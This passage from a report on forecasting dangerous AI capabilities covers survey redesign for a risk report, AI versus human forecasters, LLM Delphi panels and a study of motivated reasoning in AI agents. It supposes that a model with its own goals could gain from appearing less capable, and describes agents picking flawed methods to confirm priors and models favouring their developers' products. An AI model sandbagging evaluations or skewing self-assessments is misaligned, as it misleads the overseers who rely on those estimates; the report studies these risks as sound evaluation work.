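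For the November assessment, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could only remove non-public information. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The company's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The outside team can reduce the company's influence over the conclusion, but readers have to trust the team about evidence they can't see.

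### The survey, rewritten

A better version of the February survey might have the title "Research work with Claude Opus 4.6" and begin like this:

> Your answers will help the company assess this model. An outside group will collect them and will not show anyone at the company who gave which answer. Suppose a team in your area has money for one new entry-level researcher but uses Claude Opus 4.6 instead, after two engineers spend three months improving its tools. (1) What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the team's manager would rate a month of its work at least as highly as a typical new researcher's? You may use decimals. (2) What is the probability with today's tools? (3) How many hours have you used the model, and for what? (4) Why might your first answer be too low? Why might it be too high?

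The original survey described the improvements as "modest", a word the risk report left out. The new wording replaces it with "two engineers for three months". The outside group would also ask the staff about 15 day-long research tasks whose results nobody knows yet. These seed questions would show whether the staff can predict what the model does.

The table gives rough costs for a survey of 60 people.

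| Change | Time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral title and wording | 1 or 2 hours | Some staff will guess the purpose anyway |
| Any percentage allowed | None | The company has to decide beforehand which probability would make it act |
| 60 people instead of 16 | 30 hours | Many will have used the new model very little |
| Follow-up with 15 people chosen at random | 15 hours, including the interviewer's time | Some puzzling answers will go unexplained |
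| Outside administration | 160 hours, or two people for two weeks | Outsiders learn about an unreleased model |
| Seed questions | 120 hours for people to check the tasks by doing them | The tasks are useless once staff have seen the results |

The total is about 325 hours, or two months of one person's work. The company can do much of this work while it is still testing the model, but it would have to delay a release planned for next week.

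The random follow-up shows how often people misread the question in either direction. If 3 of the 15 did, about a fifth of all the answers are probably unreliable. The interviewers can also question people whose answers conflict, provided they set the rule in advance and apply it in both directions. Someone who calls replacement unlikely but reports that the model finishes week-long projects alone should get the same call as someone who calls replacement likely but reports that the model doesn't. In a survey of only 16, it's simpler to call everyone. The company should publish the answers from both before and after the calls.

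A larger sample may include more people who know little about the model, so Greenblatt would rather ask well-informed people. Reporting heavy users' answers separately shows whether this affects the results, and requires no extra questions because the survey already asks about hours of use.

The seed questions test whether staff know what the model can do, but not whether they misjudge its effect on their own work. To test that, the company would have to repeat METR's trial on a small scale, randomly choosing who may use AI for a task and comparing people's estimates with measured times. If AI doubles their speed, a task that takes eight hours without it wastes four, and some staff will refuse to work without it, as developers in METR's trial did.

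A company with only a day to spare should start with the percentage box, which takes no extra time and removes one of the problems that METR rated significant. METR's doubt about whether staff are calibrated is harder to address because that requires seed questions or a trial. A company that can't run either can prepare the safeguards that a "yes" would require, as Anthropic largely did in February, so that the release doesn't depend on the survey being right.

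## Using language models as panellists

An organiser may not have time to assemble a panel of thirteen people before a release decision. Language models are available at any hour, and during 2026 the best AI forecasting systems caught up with top human forecasters on ordinary questions about the news. This makes them candidates for the panel, but the result may not carry over to questions about dangerous capabilities, which are rarely of that kind.

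### How AI compares with top forecasters

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the latest round by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The choice of bots still matters a great deal, as a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question. The four most accurate individual forecasters were all human.

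In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and had never been won by an AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). While the Cup was under way, de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) likened such results to exhibition matches, although he works with an AI forecasting company.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn. Good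 Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that AI has not equalled superforecasters in the company's client work. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, and admits that its sample is small.

ForecastBench also shows participants the market's own probability on its market questions, which is a large hint. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated how much this helps. On the benchmark's scale, 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50.

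| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the test models did little better than someone who always says 50%. They lacked the research tools that the best systems use, and Dominus did not compare those systems with and without the price. Still, nobody trades on how many defended companies a criminal group would break into, so a panel answering that question has no price to start from.

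### Conditional questions and AI progress

Most questions in these contests concern events that resolve within months and resemble earlier events. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* cites typical questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by March. Base rates and company news help a lot with such questions, but much less with judging whether an attack that nobody has attempted would work.

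Conditional questions are harder for AI too. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters. The institute was preparing a new test.

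Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the question a decision-maker cares about. Suppose developers put their strongest safeguards on the models they consider most dangerous. Serious misuse could then be more common among heavily guarded models, even if the safeguards prevent a lot of it. A forecaster who knows only that a model has strong safeguards could correctly raise the probability of misuse, and a careless reader would conclude that safeguards increase misuse.

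One remedy is to specify the other factors that matter, such as how capable the model is and who can use it. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel to assess but not for an AI system. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI can isolate causes in this way. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do in the real world.

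AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI, as people often do. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI announced a solution to one.

### Scalable Delphi, step by step

Lorenz and Fritz replaced everyone in a Delphi study, including the facilitator, with a language model. Their procedure has four steps:

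1. The organisers write a persona for each of five panellists. For cybersecurity questions, these were a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
2. Each panellist receives the same evidence and privately gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons.
3. A model acting as mediator summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone.
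4. Each panellist reads the summary, then revises or keeps its estimate and explains why.

The organisers then take the mean or median of the final estimates. All five panellists run on the same model, so they differ only in their personas.

To test accuracy, the researchers hid one AI system's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' results. They repeated this for every system on three benchmarks. The estimates from the two most advanced models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98. These estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the average of the other systems.

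These results are good, but they come from a single round of private estimates, so they don't show whether the mediator and the revision help. The highest figures are also partly due to easy distinctions between kinds of task. The BountyBench benchmark, for example, mixes finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws, and AI systems are far better at repairing flaws than at finding them. Within each kind of task, the correlation on BountyBench was 0.71.

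When the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and below zero on the other two. A negative correlation is expected from guessing near the average of the visible scores, because hiding a high score lowers that average. The panel's estimates evidently relied on prior knowledge of the named systems. Both models made much larger errors when asked to recall one benchmark's results without any evidence, so the panel hadn't simply memorised the scores.

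An unreleased model has no reputation for a panel to draw on, so the organisers would have to supply a detailed description and early test results. The model may also outperform all earlier ones. On the CyberGym benchmark, the panels' estimates were least accurate when the hidden system outperformed every system they had seen.

The panellists' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The instructions asked for a plausible range without setting a confidence level, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals. They consider disagreement between models, and the spread of estimates before the mediator's summary, better signs of uncertainty.

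### The ransom question

Lorenz and Fritz also used two AI panels to rerun the ransomware study in which nine human experts had answered 50 questions. The GPT-5.1 panel took 11 minutes and cost $11. Its medians were close to the human experts' medians for most of the probabilities, but both AI panels gave much lower figures than the experts for the average ransom.

The cause was the wording of the question. The briefing sheet said that 30% of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000. The question asked for the average ransom "across all successful attacks", which could include the victims who pay nothing. Four of the five panellists on each AI panel read it that way and started from 0.30 × $550,000, or $165,000. The human experts started from $550,000, as the study's organisers had intended. When the researchers reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, every AI panellist's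 estimate for the weakest hypothetical model was within 6% of $550,000.

Human organisers could easily have missed this ambiguity, because their experts happened to read the question as intended. The researchers had to look hard for the explanation because the Claude panellists' written reasons did not mention the calculation. It appeared only in the longer record of the model's reasoning.

The discussion round made the Claude panel worse. One panellist had understood the question and estimated $575,000. After the mediator's summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, that panellist cut its estimate to $275,000 because it "was an outlier on the high side". The corresponding GPT-5.1 panellist kept its estimate and correctly guessed that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

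### When an agent expects a particular answer

An AI panellist that analyses evidence itself may also favour conclusions it already believes. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents identical data under different labels, in 1,800 runs covering medicine, elections and military forecasting.

In the medical task, agents analysed 20,000 invented health records and decided whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The records called the exposure alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or just "exposure X". In a separate earlier test, all four agents had rated alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least likely. The data contained a harmful effect whatever the label, so the right answer was always yes. But an agent could hide much of the effect by adjusting for clinic visits and medication that came after the exposure, which is a mistake because the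 exposure can influence both.

Yang also built data in which the exposure had no harmful effect but the same mistake made it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent based its final answer on the mistaken method.

| Agent | Real harm, "alcohol" | Real harm, "vaccine" | No harm, "alcohol" | No harm, "vaccine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
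| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM used the mistaken method more often for vaccines than for alcohol when it hid a real harm, and more often for alcohol than for vaccines when it made a false harm appear. In both cases, the mistake moved the result towards the model's prior. Claude showed this pattern only when the harm was real, and GPT-5.6 Sol never showed it.

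The labels also changed how long agents searched. When the harm was real, Claude ran an average of 4.5 further commands after first trying the sound method if the exposure was labelled "vaccine", and 1.1 if it was labelled "alcohol". GLM concluded that the exposure was harmful in every alcohol run and in 12% of vaccine runs. Telling GLM more clearly what to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure raised the vaccine figure to 46%.

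Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive. The experiment varied what the agents expected, not what they wanted, so it doesn't show wishful thinking. Checking a surprising result more carefully can also be sensible, as when the sceptic rightly lost some trust in a test that gave an unexpected yes. It is harder to defend using a method when it gives the expected answer and dropping it when it doesn't. In the election and military tasks, most agents' conclusions also shifted towards their expectations, but there was weaker evidence about how they reached them.

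A panel on AI could face the same problem if its models expect new systems to be little better than old ones. They might immediately accept a test result in which a system failed at hacking, but search for flaws in the test if the system succeeded.

### Copies and conflicts of interest

Agreement among five copies of one model is weak evidence that their estimates are right, so the copies can't stand in for five experts. In the ransomware rerun, estimates from different personas on one model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before the mediator's summary, which reduced the difference to 0.5. Estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it.

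Adding more copies of the same model barely reduces the panel's error. If every copy's answers are 10 points too low on average and individual answers have a standard deviation of 3 points, the earlier formula for a panel's error gives 10.1 points for the average of five copies and 10.0 for the average of 500. Someone who treated the 500 copies as independent experts would calculate a standard error of about 0.1 points and think the estimate was almost exact.

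Using models from several developers helps, but they may have learned from much the same text. They can also disagree widely. For the number of criminal groups that would use the most capable hypothetical model, the GPT-5.1 panel's median was 27 and the Claude panel's was 175, while the human experts said 30. Averaging the two AI panels would have given about 100, far from all three estimates. Human panels aren't fully independent of AI either. Top forecasters already use it for research, as de Neufville notes, so panellists who consult the same chatbot may pick up the same mistake.

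A model asked about its own capabilities, or its developer's products, has something like a conflict of interest. The developer trained it and may have written its instructions, and its training data may include the developer's claims about safety. A model with goals of its own could also gain from appearing less capable. The accuracy tests above included systems built on OpenAI and Anthropic models, but the overall error figures combine all systems, so they can't be used to detect favouritism.

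Organisers can test for it by giving models identical descriptions of a system and changing only the developer's name. Here are invented estimates of the chance that the system could break into a defended company:

| | System labelled as Company A's | System labelled as Company B's |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 20% | 30% |
| Company B's model | 28% | 26% |

Each model gives its own developer's system a lower estimate than the other model does. If the models were only drawing on information that Company A's systems were weaker, both would rate them lower by a similar amount. But Company A's model rates the system labelled as Company A's 10 points below the one labelled as Company B's, while Company B's model rates it 2 points above, a difference of 12 points. If answers vary by 10 points from run to run, 100 runs for each of the four combinations of model and label give that difference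 a standard error of 2 points. All 400 runs would cost about $12 at the 3 cents per answer that GPT-5.1 cost in one of Lorenz and Fritz's reruns. The result could still have an innocent explanation, such as each model having more information about its own developer's products, but it would be a good reason not to rely on either model.

### Dividing the work

Models are most useful before the human panel meets, because finding an ambiguous question then takes much less effort than finding it after thirteen people have answered. For the question about 100 defended companies, the organisers could give two wordings to models from three developers, 20 times each, and check whether the reasons show different interpretations. If some answers are based on a week of attempts and others on a year, the question needs a time limit.

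The organisers could then remove one item at a time from the evidence pack and see how much the estimates change. If leaving out the Zero Energy result changes them by 20 points, the human panel should spend time on how well that test represents a real company. A large change doesn't prove that the evidence deserves so much weight. When Lorenz and Fritz added recent measurements to a study of melting ice sheets, GPT-5.1's forecasts of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%, but Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that this was the right amount.

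People should make the estimate that the decision depends on. A professional hacker can draw on failed break-ins that nobody wrote up, and a decision-maker can question her about them. The human panellists should give their first private estimates before they see any from a model. The final report can show the models' estimates separately, with one figure per model regardless of how many times it was run.

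Running a language model costs little, so organisers can easily keep trying until one gives a convenient answer. They should therefore choose the models, prompt wording and number of runs in advance, and keep every result. If the evidence pack contains confidential or hazardous details, they should use only models that run on computers they control.

### What would justify a larger role

The new superforecaster round will give a fairer comparison on ordinary questions, especially if some have no market price. For dangerous capabilities, a better test would be to give AI and human panels the same seed questions about unpublished results, covering a variety of systems and testers. Both should also be compared with a simple trend line, which human panels have often failed to beat.

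Forty such questions would be enough to reveal serious overconfidence. If a panel's 80% ranges are well calibrated, about 32 of the 40 should contain the truth, and there is only about a 2% chance that 26 or fewer will. An AI panel that passed this check and was at least as accurate as the human panellists could reasonably provide routine forecasts of the next hacking test.

Estimating what criminals or beginners would achieve with a model requires different evidence. Organisers could ask AI panels to forecast the results of the next laboratory trial with beginners, including the success rate without AI, and record the answers before the trial starts. They should use models whose training ended before anyone knew the results. One trial would not be enough to judge a panel, because one that habitually gives low estimates would have seemed very accurate in 2025.
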